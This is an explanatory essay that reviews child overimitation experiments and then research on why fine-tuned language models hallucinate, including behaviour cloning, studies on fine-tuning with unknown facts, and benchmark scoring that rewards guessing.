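McGuigan and Robertson (2015), in *The influence of peers on the tendency of 3- and 4-year-old children*, found children who copied steps they apparently knew were unnecessary. After watching two other children open a puzzle box, the three- and four-year-olds rarely performed the useless steps. They began to include those steps when more children demonstrated them, but dropped them again on a final turn in private.

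A false belief about the box would have remained after the other children left. McGuigan and Robertson conclude that the children had been conforming to the group. But the study is a poor test of automatic causal encoding, because Lyons and colleagues' account concerns the actions of adults. A three-year-old has good reason to think that an adult knows how a box works, but much less reason to think that another three-year-old does. The study shows that conformity can produce overimitation without any causal mistake, but not that conformity explains why children copy adults.

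In the Edinburgh Zoo study, however, most visitors copied a stranger's useless steps even after the stranger had wandered off. Whiten and colleagues argue that social motives can't easily explain this, and that causal accounts do better. The visitors may have assumed, without much thought, that the stranger's actions had something to do with getting the card out. But Whiten and colleagues also note that such automatic encoding leaves little room for flexible copying, and the children in McGuigan and Robertson's study copied very flexibly.

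### Old and new objects

Marsh and colleagues suggest that causal reasoning may drive copying in children under five, with social motives taking over later. Moraru and colleagues' results don't fit this idea well, because the youngest children in their study adjusted to the wording, while the older ones copied regardless of it.

The kind of object seems a better guide to whether children think the useless actions work. Lyons and colleagues found that children persistently copied useless actions on mechanisms they had never seen before. Children could quite plausibly misunderstand how such a mechanism works even when they can see its parts through transparent walls. Marsh and colleagues cite research in which children misjudged which actions mattered on even very simple objects. The demonstrator's tools can add to the confusion. In Horner and Whiten's experiment, the demonstrator used the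 same rod to strike the useless barrier and to pull out the reward. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* suggests that when a tool visibly works for one step, another step with the same tool may look useful too. It cites an experiment by Frick and colleagues in which children copied less when the demonstrator circled a bottle with a string and then used a different tool, a hooked pipe cleaner, to get the reward out.

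Children are much less likely to make such mistakes with ordinary boxes. Lyons and colleagues' training depended on this, since even many of the younger children learned to say that the feather had nothing to do with opening the jar. A seven-year-old who strokes a box twice before getting a toy lion out, then points to the clown when asked about the stroking, probably understands how the box opens.

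## When children copy useless actions and when they drop them

A child who has watched an adult get the reward without the useless steps has good evidence that they are unnecessary. If she still performs them, it is less likely to be because she misunderstands the mechanism. Psychologists have therefore shown children two ways of opening the same box, one with useless steps and one without, and varied the circumstances to see when children switch.

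### Two adults with two methods

Schleihauf's doctoral thesis, *Why do we imitate nonsense?* (2018), describes three studies with a transparent box that held a magnetic marble, which children could exchange for stickers. To get the marble out, they only had to open a flap and insert a magnetic rod. The inefficient demonstrator also clapped, pushed a lever on top of the box, tapped the rod on one palm and used it to press a button on the side, though neither the lever nor the button did anything.

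In the first study (Hoehl, Zettersten and colleagues, 2014), five-year-olds watched an adult use the inefficient method and took a turn, then watched a different adult use the efficient method and took another. Some of the adults had played a warm-up game with the child and talked to her during the demonstration. Others were strangers who never spoke to her or looked her in the eye. The children were alone for both turns, and the experimenters had told them to get the marble however they liked.

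On the first turn, children copied the useless steps about equally often whether the adult had talked to them or ignored them. This was surprising because one influential theory holds that children take eye contact and direct speech as signs that an adult is about to teach something worth knowing. On the second turn, children dropped the useless steps if the efficient adult had talked to them, but kept the steps if that adult had ignored them.

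In their later review, Hoehl and colleagues argue that automatic causal encoding can hardly explain why some children kept the extra steps, unless a child can watch somebody succeed without them and still falsely believe they are needed. The friendly adult and the silent one did exactly the same things to the box, so that belief should have been equally likely to survive either demonstration. But a child may pay less attention to a stranger who ignores her, and if she missed how the stranger got the marble, she learned nothing new about the box. The friendly adult may also have seemed to give permission to skip the extra steps.

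Nielsen and Blank avoided this problem in a 2011 study by having all the children watch both methods. One adult opened a container with useless steps and another opened it without them. One adult then left, and the other handed the container to the child. Hoehl and colleagues report that children performed the useless steps if the adult who had used them stayed, and left them out if that adult had gone. Both groups had seen that the steps were unnecessary, so what they knew about the container cannot explain the difference.

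### Learning the efficient method first

In the 2014 study, children had already performed the useless steps before they saw a better method, so they may have kept doing them partly out of habit. In a 2018 study with the marble box, Schleihauf, Graetz and colleagues reversed the order. Five-year-olds first saw and tried the efficient method, then watched another adult add the useless steps. Most ignored the addition. A few switched, but as a group the children performed the useless steps no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. This was true even when the efficient adult had been silent and the inefficient one had talked to them.

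Speidel, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing imitation*, expected a similar result but found the opposite. They showed 43 children aged about two to five a video of a man pulling open a compartment in a clear-covered box by hand and taking out a felt star. Nearly all the children copied him successfully. In a second video, a man removed two loose parts that weren't holding the box shut, then used one of them, a stick, to pull the compartment open. The children then copied this clumsier method about as much as children who had never seen the efficient one.

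Speidel and colleagues' scoring makes the result sound more dramatic than it is. Children got one point for each part they removed, one for pulling with the stick and one for taking out the star. Taking out the star is necessary, and the stick does open the box, so neither is strictly overimitation. Also, few children in the comparison group, which saw no video, worked out how to open the box by hand, so the children who had just learned how could outscore them simply by taking out the star.

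The figures for the stick are easier to interpret. Nobody in the comparison group used it to open the box, but 29% of the younger children and 50% of the older ones did after the second video, although they had very recently been shown that a hand was enough. Many children therefore gave up an easy method for a harder one. But at least half of each age group did not use the stick, so these results differ from the marble box results in degree.

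Age probably doesn't explain the rest of the conflict. The children with the marble box were five, and in Speidel and colleagues' study the older children switched *more*. Speidel and colleagues suggest that the rewards made the difference. Children who fumbled with the marble box might lose a marble and the stickers they could trade it for, whereas the children looking for the star received stickers at the end whether they found it or not. With nothing at stake, they may have thought they were supposed to learn whatever the man was showing them.

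Another experiment they cite makes this explanation less convincing. Five- and six-year-olds watched a video of a person or a robot getting a marble out of a box inefficiently, then efficiently, then inefficiently again. The children copied the useless steps, dropped them, and then resumed them, even though they were working for a marble and knew they could skip those steps. However, they had learned the inefficient method first.

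The instructions and who was present may matter more. In the marble-box study, children were alone and were told they could get the marble however they liked. Schleihauf, citing Moraru and colleagues, notes that this wording produces less copying than "It's your turn". In Speidel and colleagues' study, the experimenter said "It's your turn!" as she handed children the box, and the children also received praise. Nielsen and Blank found that an adult's presence can lead children to resume useless steps even when they know the steps are unnecessary. The demonstrators also differed. Two adults using different methods look like people with different habits, but if one man teaches a method and then demonstrates another, a child may take the second as the next lesson. Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, they can't show how much each difference contributes.

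Whether children copy useless steps may also depend on how they learned the efficient method. In a 2013 study by Wood, Kendal and Flynn, described by Hoehl and colleagues, five-year-olds either explored a container for themselves or watched a puppet open it. Both groups then saw alternative methods with useless steps. The children who had worked out the container themselves were less likely to adopt those steps than those who had learned from the puppet.

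### Copying to be like someone

In *The Social Side of Imitation*, Over and Carpenter explain such results by what the child wants. A child who only wants to learn how to get a result, and trusts her own judgement, copies selectively, while one who wants to be like the demonstrator, or feels pressure to fit in, copies faithfully. Psychologists call this the affiliation account. It holds that children can copy to tell someone, roughly, "I am like you", which would explain why Nielsen and Blank's children copied whichever adult was present.

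Other findings fit this view. Over and Carpenter report that children copied an adult more faithfully after watching videos in which a group of shapes excluded one of its members. In another study, five-year-olds tried to make sure the demonstrator could see them copying. Over and Carpenter also cite an experiment in which four-year-olds answered a question after hearing other children agree on a wrong answer. The four-year-olds went along with the majority in about 40% of trials when they answered publicly, and almost never when they answered in private.

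No one was watching the children with the marble box, though, and some of them copied a stranger who had ignored them. Over and Carpenter allow for this because, on their account, people can feel social pressure that no one is applying and can have social goals without being aware of them. That may well be true, but it makes the account harder to test, because a child could have a social reason to copy whether or not anyone is watching.

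A better test varies how much reason the child has to identify with the demonstrator. In the third study in Schleihauf's thesis, five-year-olds joined a team and put on its coloured shirt, then watched a member of their own team or the other team use the marble box. They copied useless steps equally often from both. They also kept those steps after a teammate had shown them the efficient method, the opposite of what the affiliation account predicts. Schleihauf suggests that the fun of forming teams turned the session into a game, so efficiency no longer mattered much.

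The same study gave some unexpected support to the affiliation account. Girls dropped the useless steps when a woman showed them the efficient method but kept them when a man did. Boys kept the steps in both cases. Children may copy people of their own sex in order to be like them, but it is not clear why only the girls did so. Schleihauf suggests that the teams made the boys more competitive, but she came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

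Over and Carpenter suggest that autistic children may lack a strong motivation to be like others. If overimitation depends on that motivation, autistic children should overimitate less. Hoehl and colleagues report that two studies found less copying in autistic children and two found no difference from other children. The groups differed in how much support the children needed and in the tasks they did, so the question remains largely open.

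### Copying because that is how it is done

Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy's norm account builds on the idea that a child can know that a step does nothing and still treat it as an essential part of a conventional activity. Suppose an adult knocks on a box, then opens it and takes out a toy. Whether the child knocks too depends on whether she thinks the task is to get the toy or to do the whole activity, just as whether a player may touch the ball by hand depends on whether the game is handball or football.

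Rules of this kind apply to everyone, so the norm account predicts that a child will object when somebody else leaves out the knock. The affiliation account doesn't obviously predict this, since a child who copies an adult to be like her has no particular reason to care how a third person opens the box.

Keupp, Behne and colleagues (2015), in *Over-imitation is not automatic*, tested both parts of the account. In one task, the experimenter first trained the children to spot useless steps, much as Lyons and colleagues did. She then put two loose pieces into a puzzle and demonstrated a new activity with a made-up name such as "daxing". She performed a useless action, then removed a strip of Velcro and turned over a transparent cup to get the puzzle piece underneath.

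In the first experiment, 32 children aged three to five each did some tasks in which the experimenter asked them to "dax" and others in which she asked only for a result, such as finding a puzzle piece. They performed the useless action in 74% of trials when asked to dax and in 29% when asked for the result. The demonstration was the same in both cases, so a child who had automatically taken the useless action for a cause should have performed it equally often in both. Children may have been following a rule even in some of the trials where they were asked only for the result, because in 6 of the 17 trials in which they added the useless action without being asked to dax, they explained that they were daxing.

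In the second experiment, Keupp and colleagues had 30 other children watch a puppet that always left out the useless action. The puppet said either that it was going to dax or that it was only going to collect a puzzle piece, not dax. Seven of the 15 children who heard it say it would dax objected at least once, compared with two of the 15 who heard it say it wouldn't. Keupp and colleagues counted only clear objections, such as an order to knock or "No, you must do it like this".

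Six children in the daxing group objected after the puppet had already achieved its goal, compared with one in the other group. These children could not have thought that leaving out the step would spoil the result, though children who objected earlier might have.

The overall difference is only five children, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives p ≈ 0.11. More than half of the children in the daxing group never objected. Children who copied the useless action were also no more likely to object than children who did not, though one might expect them to be if the same rule lay behind both behaviors.

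The made-up name probably helped too, because it suggests that everything the adult does belongs to one activity. Most puzzle-box experiments don't name what the demonstrator does, so Keupp and colleagues show that preschoolers can treat a useless step as a rule, but not how often they do so unprompted. Hoehl and colleagues describe experiments with other cues, in which preschoolers copied more faithfully when the objects ended up exactly where they had started, so that the actions had no visible result, and when several people had performed the actions in the same way.

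The affiliation account can explain the objections if we assume that a child who wants to please the demonstrator also believes that the demonstrator wants everyone to do it her way, and that it is the child's job to see that they do. But as Kenward pointed out in 2012, a child who believes this already thinks that people *ought* to perform the step. The affiliation account then includes most of the norm account.

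A useless action is even harder to mistake for a step in getting the reward if it comes after the reward is out. In 2015, Nielsen, Kapitány and Elkins demonstrated such actions to children, who copied them at a high rate. Hoehl and colleagues take this as evidence that the children saw the actions as ritual or required behaviour, though a child might still suppose that the last step resets the box for next time.

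Children can also set aside a rule for a more important one. In a 2016 experiment by Keupp and others, children copied a useless action less when it made the experimenter lose something valuable, and they objected less when a puppet left it out. In Lyons and colleagues' study, children racing a puppet kept performing useless steps even though these slowed them down. Harm to another person may therefore matter more to children than a disadvantage to themselves, although the experiments differed in too many other ways for a direct comparison.

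### What the demonstrator knows

If children copy in order to learn, they should give more weight to an adult who knows what she is doing. Burdett, McGuigan and colleagues (2018), in *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’*, tested this with 165 children aged four to seven at Edinburgh Zoo, using the clear and opaque boxes from Horner and Whiten's experiment. Each child watched two adults, one of whom included useless steps. For some children, the experimenter first took that adult behind a low screen and taught her how to get the prize out. These children could see that a lesson was going on and hear the stick hitting the inside of the box. Neither adult got a prize out during the demonstration, so the children didn't know which method would work.

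The six- and seven-year-olds responded as follows. The score runs from 0, for no useless actions, to 6.

| Box and demonstrators | Children who copied any useless step | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, neither adult taught | 20% | 0.5 |
| Clear, inefficient adult taught | 26% | 1.1 |
| Opaque, neither adult taught | 50% | 2.3 |
| Opaque, inefficient adult taught | 74% | 3.2 |

Burdett and colleagues conclude that both the box and the lesson affected copying in this age group. The evidence is good for the box but weak for the lesson. Scores were higher after the lesson with either box, but neither increase was statistically significant (p = 0.25 for each). The finding that 74% of children preferred the taught adult's method comes from the opaque box, where copying a better-informed adult is just sensible learning. Among the four- and five-year-olds, neither the lesson nor the type of box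 made a reliable difference.

Other studies also suggest that the demonstrator's knowledge has a modest effect on copying. Hoehl and colleagues describe one in which five-year-olds copied more useless steps from an adult than from a child, but were little affected by whether the demonstrator claimed to know the task. It does seem to matter whether the demonstrator is the child's own teacher.

More surprisingly, only about 30% of all the children who used the clear box copied any useless step, whereas most visitors in Whiten and colleagues' study at the same zoo did so after seeing a single demonstrator. One adult leaving out the useless steps may have been enough to make them seem optional, even though nobody had seen her succeed.

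### Blanket and reflective copying

Schleihauf proposes a dual-mode model to explain why the demonstrator's behaviour made so little difference on the first turn with the marble box and so much on the second. In the first mode, blanket copying, a child copies whatever seems to go with success without considering whether each step is needed. This is close to Whiten's idea of copying everything first and refining it later. It differs from automatic causal encoding because the child could recognise that a step is useless but hasn't thought about it.

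Once the child sees someone succeed without the extra steps, she realises that she has a choice. In the second mode, reflective copying, she weighs what she wants. She may want to get the marble quickly, fit in with the adult or follow a rule. Schleihauf adds that the child may simply enjoy pushing levers. Who demonstrated the steps, and how, can now affect her decision.

This is a problem for the model, because experiments with only one demonstrator have also found that circumstances affect copying. Schleihauf answers that some actions make children think sooner than others. In all three of her studies, children copied the steps that touched the marble box much more than the clapping or the tap on the palm. Levers and buttons usually do something, so a child may push them without stopping to think. Clapping cannot plausibly release a marble, so the child has to find another reason to clap,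 and whether there seems to be one depends on the situation.

That distinction helps explain why children who were alone in Lyons and colleagues' study mostly ignored actions on the cut-off container, while many children in Clay and Tennie's study copied gestures with the experimenter beside them. A later study by Clay, Over and Tennie, which Schleihauf cites, found that four-year-olds preferred to copy actions that touched the object. Six-year-olds copied both these actions and gestures that didn't touch it, and they copied the gestures most when the demonstrator presented them as the proper way to do things.

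The model provides no independent way to tell which mode a child is in. Researchers have to infer the mode from the result, concluding that the child was copying in blanket fashion if the demonstrator's manner made no difference and reflecting if it did. The model can therefore fit most results after the fact, so its predictions are a better test of it.

One prediction is that older children copy fewer superficial touches, such as taps on a lid, because they can more easily see that these do nothing. Hoehl and colleagues cite a study of familiar activities, such as making a sandwich, in which children copied fewer useless steps at five than at three. But in Marsh and colleagues' study, older children copied superficial touches more. Schleihauf could reply that those older children saw that the taps were useless and copied them for social reasons, but that would make the prediction very hard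 to refute.

She also suggests that time pressure makes children more likely to copy every action. If so, children in a hurry would copy a silent stranger as readily as a friendly adult, even after seeing a more efficient method. Lyons and colleagues' follow-up, which hurried the children, is not a clean test of this because the experimenter had also told them that the study was over, giving them a separate reason to stop copying.

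## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

A child who pushes a useless lever is copying an action she saw, but a language model fine-tuned on a writer's answers has to copy them without access to the knowledge behind them. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023 that this mismatch between what the writer knew and what the model knows teaches models to make things up.

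The news site The Decoder reports his example. Suppose the fine-tuning data include the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the base model learned this in pretraining, the example only teaches it to give an answer it already has. Now suppose the data also ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the model has never stored the answer, "Solo". Training pushes it to produce the title anyway, so it may learn to give a title when it has none stored, even though the annotator's answer is correct.

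Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restates the argument at greater length and considers what the model might learn from such an example. It may just memorise that question and its answer, which is harmless but not very useful, because developers want the model to handle questions outside the training data. If the model generalises instead, it learns to make answers up.

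The mismatch can also train a model to withhold what it knows, if the demonstrator writes "I don't know" where the model could have answered. Goldberg warns that this can happen when developers train one model on another's outputs, since the two probably know different facts. Human annotators can't easily avoid either problem, because they don't know what the base model knows.

Leo Gao had made much the same case in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, and worked out what imitation amounts to when the demonstrator has information that the model lacks. Call the missing fact $h$ (the botanist's birthplace, say) and the text that depends on it $x$. Since the model has no access to $h$, the closest it can get to the writer's behaviour is the average over every value $h$ might have:

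$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Drawing a text from this average is the same as picking a birthplace at random, weighted by plausibility, and then writing as though one had looked it up. An ideal imitator therefore guesses without showing it, because the writer it imitates wasn't guessing. Gao also describes the reverse case, in which a model that knows more than its demonstrator gathers information it doesn't need. He considers that less dangerous, though it could lead people to underestimate the model.

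### What a refusal costs

A made-up example shows how the loss applies to a refusal. Suppose a model knows nothing about a minor composer except that she was born in one of 50 particular years, and for simplicity that each possible answer is a single choice. If the model spreads its probability evenly over those years, each gets 0.02, and the loss on whichever year the demonstrator gives is $\ln 50$, about 3.91.

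Suppose the model puts half its probability on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly. Each year gets 0.01, and the loss rises to $\ln 100$, about 4.61. The refusal adds 0.69 to the loss for this and every similar example. Unless the model learns the composer's birth year, it can reduce the loss only by moving probability from the refusal to the years.

Training on an example raises the score of the demonstrated answer and lowers the score of every other answer in proportion to its probability, so it lowers a refusal with probability 0.5 fifty times as much as a wrong year with probability 0.01. Across composers born in different years, the changes to the years' scores partly cancel out. But the demonstrator never refuses, so every example lowers the refusal's score. After training on many composers, the model refuses less often but is no better at predicting when a new one was born.

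The same arithmetic applies when the demonstrator withholds an answer the model knows. If the model gives the correct year a probability of 0.9 and "I don't know" a probability of 0.1, and the demonstrator writes "I don't know", the loss is $\ln 10$, about 2.30. Training then moves probability from the correct year to "I don't know".

The example assumes that the base model would admit ignorance, but Goldberg notes that a model may never say "I don't know" in the first place, in which case training has little refusal to remove. One commenter on his post asked why a model whose parameters can all change wouldn't simply store the new fact, as it does in pretraining. Another pointed to OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, in which the versions trained only with SFT made things up less than those that also had reinforcement learning. A third replied that this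 was true only of the largest model. In 2023 there was little direct evidence to settle any of these questions.

### Four levels of knowledge

In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues ran one of the early controlled tests. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of a Google base model, on short factual questions from EntityQuestions. Each question is based on a fact that links two things, such as who founded an organisation or where a place is. The model had to answer from memory, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

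They first had to find out which facts the model already knew. For each question, they wrote ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen example questions and answers of the same kind. With each prompt, they recorded the model's top answer, which it reaches by always taking the most probable next token, and 16 further answers drawn with some randomness. That made 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in total. They then sorted the questions into four levels:

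| Level | What the base model answered | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Top answer right with all ten prompts | 24% |
| Maybe known | Top answer right with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Top answer never right, but a random draw sometimes was | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% |

For instance, the model always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind but never placed Benedict in Hubbard County. The "unknown" label seems accurate, because even after fine-tuning on other questions, the models got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

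### Learning the unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They trained the model on each set for 50 passes, by which point it reproduced every training answer. They also recorded its performance at the early-stopping point, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after five to ten passes.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When its accuracy on the test questions peaked, it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples from the training set made hardly any difference to accuracy at that point. With further training, the model learned the unknown facts too, and its accuracy fell, with larger drops when more of the training facts were unknown. When Gekhman and colleagues removed the unknown examples,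 long training lowered accuracy only slightly.

They summarised the pattern with a linear equation:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, each divided by the size of the training set, and accuracy is in percent. Learning unknown examples lowers accuracy slightly more than learning the same number of known ones raises it. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

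The clearest figures come from models that Gekhman and colleagues trained on one level at a time. The last two columns cover only the questions the base model had answered correctly with every prompt.

| Trained only on | All questions, stopped early | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known, stopped early | Highly known, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known facts | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
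| Maybe known facts | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known facts | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown facts | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix of all four | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to more than 40% of the questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly. This forgetting is the second sense of "hallucination". Training on the natural mix caused far less forgetting, even though more than a third of the questions in EntityQuestions are unknown to the model. The worst results therefore come from an unusual mix of training data as well as unusually long training.

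The best training examples were facts that the model knew only some of the time ("maybe known"). Training on these instead of on highly known facts raised accuracy on other maybe-known questions from 60.1% to 69.9% and barely lowered it on highly known ones. A model seems to get better at retrieving facts it knows unreliably by training on other such facts, so SFT can teach it more than a style of answering.

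### How far this supports Schulman

Schulman's argument predicts that the model will answer questions even when it doesn't know the answer. Gekhman and colleagues found that it starts to miss questions it used to answer correctly, which doesn't obviously follow from that argument. A model that had merely stopped refusing would still name Ernest Holmes. Cloning explains the loss only if the model learned something broader, such as giving an answer of the right type without using its stored knowledge, even when it knows the fact.

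Gekhman and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. They kept seven relations out of training, and accuracy fell on those too. Training on the locations of unfamiliar places, for example, could cause errors about who founded a company. A general habit of ungrounded answering would have this effect, but interference between new facts and stored ones might too, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate the two.

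A 2024 study by Kang and colleagues, which Gekhman and colleagues cite, bears more directly on the prediction. When their fine-tuned model was given a question it couldn't answer, its response resembled those paired with unfamiliar questions in the training data. We would expect this from Schulman's argument, since a model whose demonstrators always answered such questions would answer them too.

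Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, on answers a few words long, and didn't mix in the other kinds of task that SFT usually includes. They found that stopping training early avoided most of the harm, but they warn that this may work less well when a training set contains many tasks on which performance peaks at different times.

### A thousand strangers

Nobody can be sure which real facts were in a model's pretraining data, so Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people. Each had an English first name, a Chinese surname, a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. The researchers taught the model about 2,000 of them through further pretraining on short biographies, each reworded many times. They used 1,000 of these people for training questions and saved the other 1,000 for the test. The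 remaining 1,000 people first appeared in the fine-tuning data.

They wrote a plain question for each of the four attributes, such as what Darreus Hsiao studied (dentistry), and 12 reasoning tasks that used the same facts. One task asked whether two people's majors belonged to the same field, and another asked for every other letter of a major's name. Most experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and they repeated key results on models of up to 32 billion parameters. Training normally lasted three passes, much closer to ordinary practice than 50.

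In the basic experiment, the model trained on all four attributes, but the facts about one of them, such as majors, all concerned unknown people. After three passes, accuracy on the majors of people the model already knew fell by more than half compared with training on known people only. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell somewhat, but less, probably because the training data still included known facts about them. It fell more on a set of real questions from EntityQuestions than on those three attributes. As in Gekhman and colleagues' study, training on unknown facts reduced accuracy on facts the model had already learned.

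Dang and colleagues then varied the share of unknown people for one attribute from 5% to 100%. When they kept the known examples of that attribute in the training data, accuracy fell slowly at first, then sharply once unknown people made up most of the examples. When they removed the known examples, so that every fact of that type was new, even the 5% setting did severe damage, although it contained very few new facts. They conclude that the share of new facts in the training data matters less than whether a whole type of knowledge is new. They found the same with real facts from EntityQuestions.

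That would help explain why the natural mix did so little harm in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, where the training data included both known and unknown facts of the same type. But the two versions also differ in how many examples the model trains on. At 5%, removing the known examples leaves a twentieth as many for that attribute, so some of the gap may come from losing useful examples rather than from training on new facts.

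When one reasoning task used only unknown people, accuracy fell most on that task, as expected. Surprisingly, it also fell more on the plain questions, including the real ones, than on other reasoning tasks. Dang and colleagues suspected that this was because the plain questions shared more words with the affected task. To check, they wrote variants of each task and found that similar wording mattered more than shared meaning. Accuracy fell by about 17% on a variant with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only about 7% on one with the same meaning in different words.

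### Looking away from the name

Dang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model. A language model's attention mechanism sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. To say what Darreus Hsiao studied, the model has to use his name, because the rest of the question is the same for everyone. The researchers measured how much attention the name received just before the model began to state the fact. As the training data included more people the model did not know, the name received less attention and the model made more errors. Training on known people had the opposite effect.

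This might happen because the model can't use an unfamiliar name to predict the answer, so giving the name weight doesn't reduce the loss at first. The words "What major did" at least narrow the answer to majors, and a model that relies on them will answer with a plausible major for anybody. This would be the broad version of cloning that Gekhman and colleagues' results seem to require, though Dang and colleagues describe it as a disturbance of attention, not a copied habit.

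A correlation doesn't show that lost attention causes the errors, so Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to what it had been before training. Errors fell substantially on both the affected attribute and the real questions. But on the real questions, attention to names fell further than it had without the penalty. They explain that the penalty also blocks the gain in attention that known facts would normally bring. Consistent with this, it lowered both attention and accuracy in a model trained only on known people. Still, accuracy on the real questions improved even though attention to names fell further, so attention to names can't be the whole explanation.

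In a further experiment, a model was trained on unknown people and then on a small batch of known ones. When the batch made up 20% of all the training data, accuracy on the plain questions came close to that of a model trained only on known people, and on the real questions it was slightly higher. Mixing the same examples in random order worked less well. Accuracy recovered even on attributes that the final batch left out. The batch contained none of the test facts, so it couldn't have taught them again, and much of the apparent forgetting must have been a failure to retrieve facts the model still stored.

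### Errors without a demonstrator

Models also make things up for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning examples. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a widely used open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors back to pretraining, and show that they would arise even if the training text contained no mistakes. Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. Any language model can do the easier task after a fashion, by accepting a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the model often fails at this, it must also often write false statements:

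$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The left side is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is how often the model misjudges a statement when half the statements are true and half are false. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements it could make. A birthday question has 364 false answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the term containing $|V|$ and $|E|$ is tiny. The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and how often things occur in the text. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

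Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen a person's birthday can't work it out. To estimate how often this will happen, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which didn't include questions or the option of saying "I don't know".

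The result doesn't mean that every language model must make things up. A program that looked answers up in a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would never make anything up, but it would be a poor model of ordinary text. The result also doesn't cover every kind of error. A model may repeat a falsehood from its training text, or it may be badly suited to a task. DeepSeek-V3, for example, miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because models process tokens rather than letters, while a related model that spelled the word out counted them correctly.

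This matters for Schulman's argument because the base model was already guessing. An invented birthplace in a fine-tuned model's answer is evidence that the demonstrations caused the invention only if the base model would have done better. Still, the two explanations are similar, because Gao treats prompting a base model as behaviour cloning too, with the writers of the pretraining text as the demonstrators. People who state a birthday in writing have usually looked it up, so a model that learns to write as they do has the same mismatch between their knowledge and its own before fine-tuning begins.

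### Scoring that rewards a guess

Even if pretraining makes models guess, later training could teach them to stop, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests favor guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a one-in-fifty chance of guessing the composer's birth year scores 0.02 points on average by guessing and nothing by refusing, so guessing has the higher average score even when the odds are poor. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined were scored this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

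Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state how confident a model should be before it answers, with a matching penalty for wrong answers. If the threshold is $t$, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points, so an answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $p - 9(1-p)$ on average, which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than 0.9. They want this built into the main tests, because developers could ignore a separate hallucination test while competing on the others.

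Simple arithmetic shows that guessing maximises the score under the usual rules. Kalai and colleagues argue that such scores are the reason models keep guessing, but this is a claim about how developers respond to scores, and they support it by reasoning about incentives rather than by experiment.

Schulman thought that models can often tell whether they know the answer to a simple question. As a remedy, he proposed demonstrations that teach them to express uncertainty, followed by reinforcement learning to teach them when to do so. Whether this works depends on what the training rewards. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers would teach models not to say "I don't know", much as the demonstrated birth years did. Goldberg suggests a high reward for a correct answer, a fairly low one for a refusal and a heavy penalty for a wrong answer.

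## Invented city names: copying or interference?

Gekhman's 2024 experiments didn't show whether behaviour cloning or interference makes models forget facts. Kaplan and colleagues later tested this and concluded that interference was the more likely cause. Gekhman, who had earlier favoured cloning, co-wrote the later study.

### Three explanations

Kaplan and colleagues first reproduced the forgetting, mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that Dang and colleagues also used. They trained it on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it didn't know. The facts were of four kinds, such as which country a place is in. During training, they tested the model on other facts it had known well beforehand. Accuracy peaked at 93% in the first pass or two, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had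 learned them. With training on known facts only, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points lower when trained on the mixed facts than when trained only on known ones.

So the damage came from learning the new facts and not from fine-tuning as such. Kaplan and colleagues consider three reasons why.

One explanation is behaviour cloning. If the model has copied a habit of answering, they expect similar losses whenever the training data contain unknown facts, whatever their subject.

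Another is limited capacity. If a model can store only so many facts, new ones will replace old ones, and the losses should be widespread and grow with the number of new facts.

The third is interference, which predicts heavy losses among facts whose internal representations resemble those of the new ones, and few losses elsewhere.

### Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

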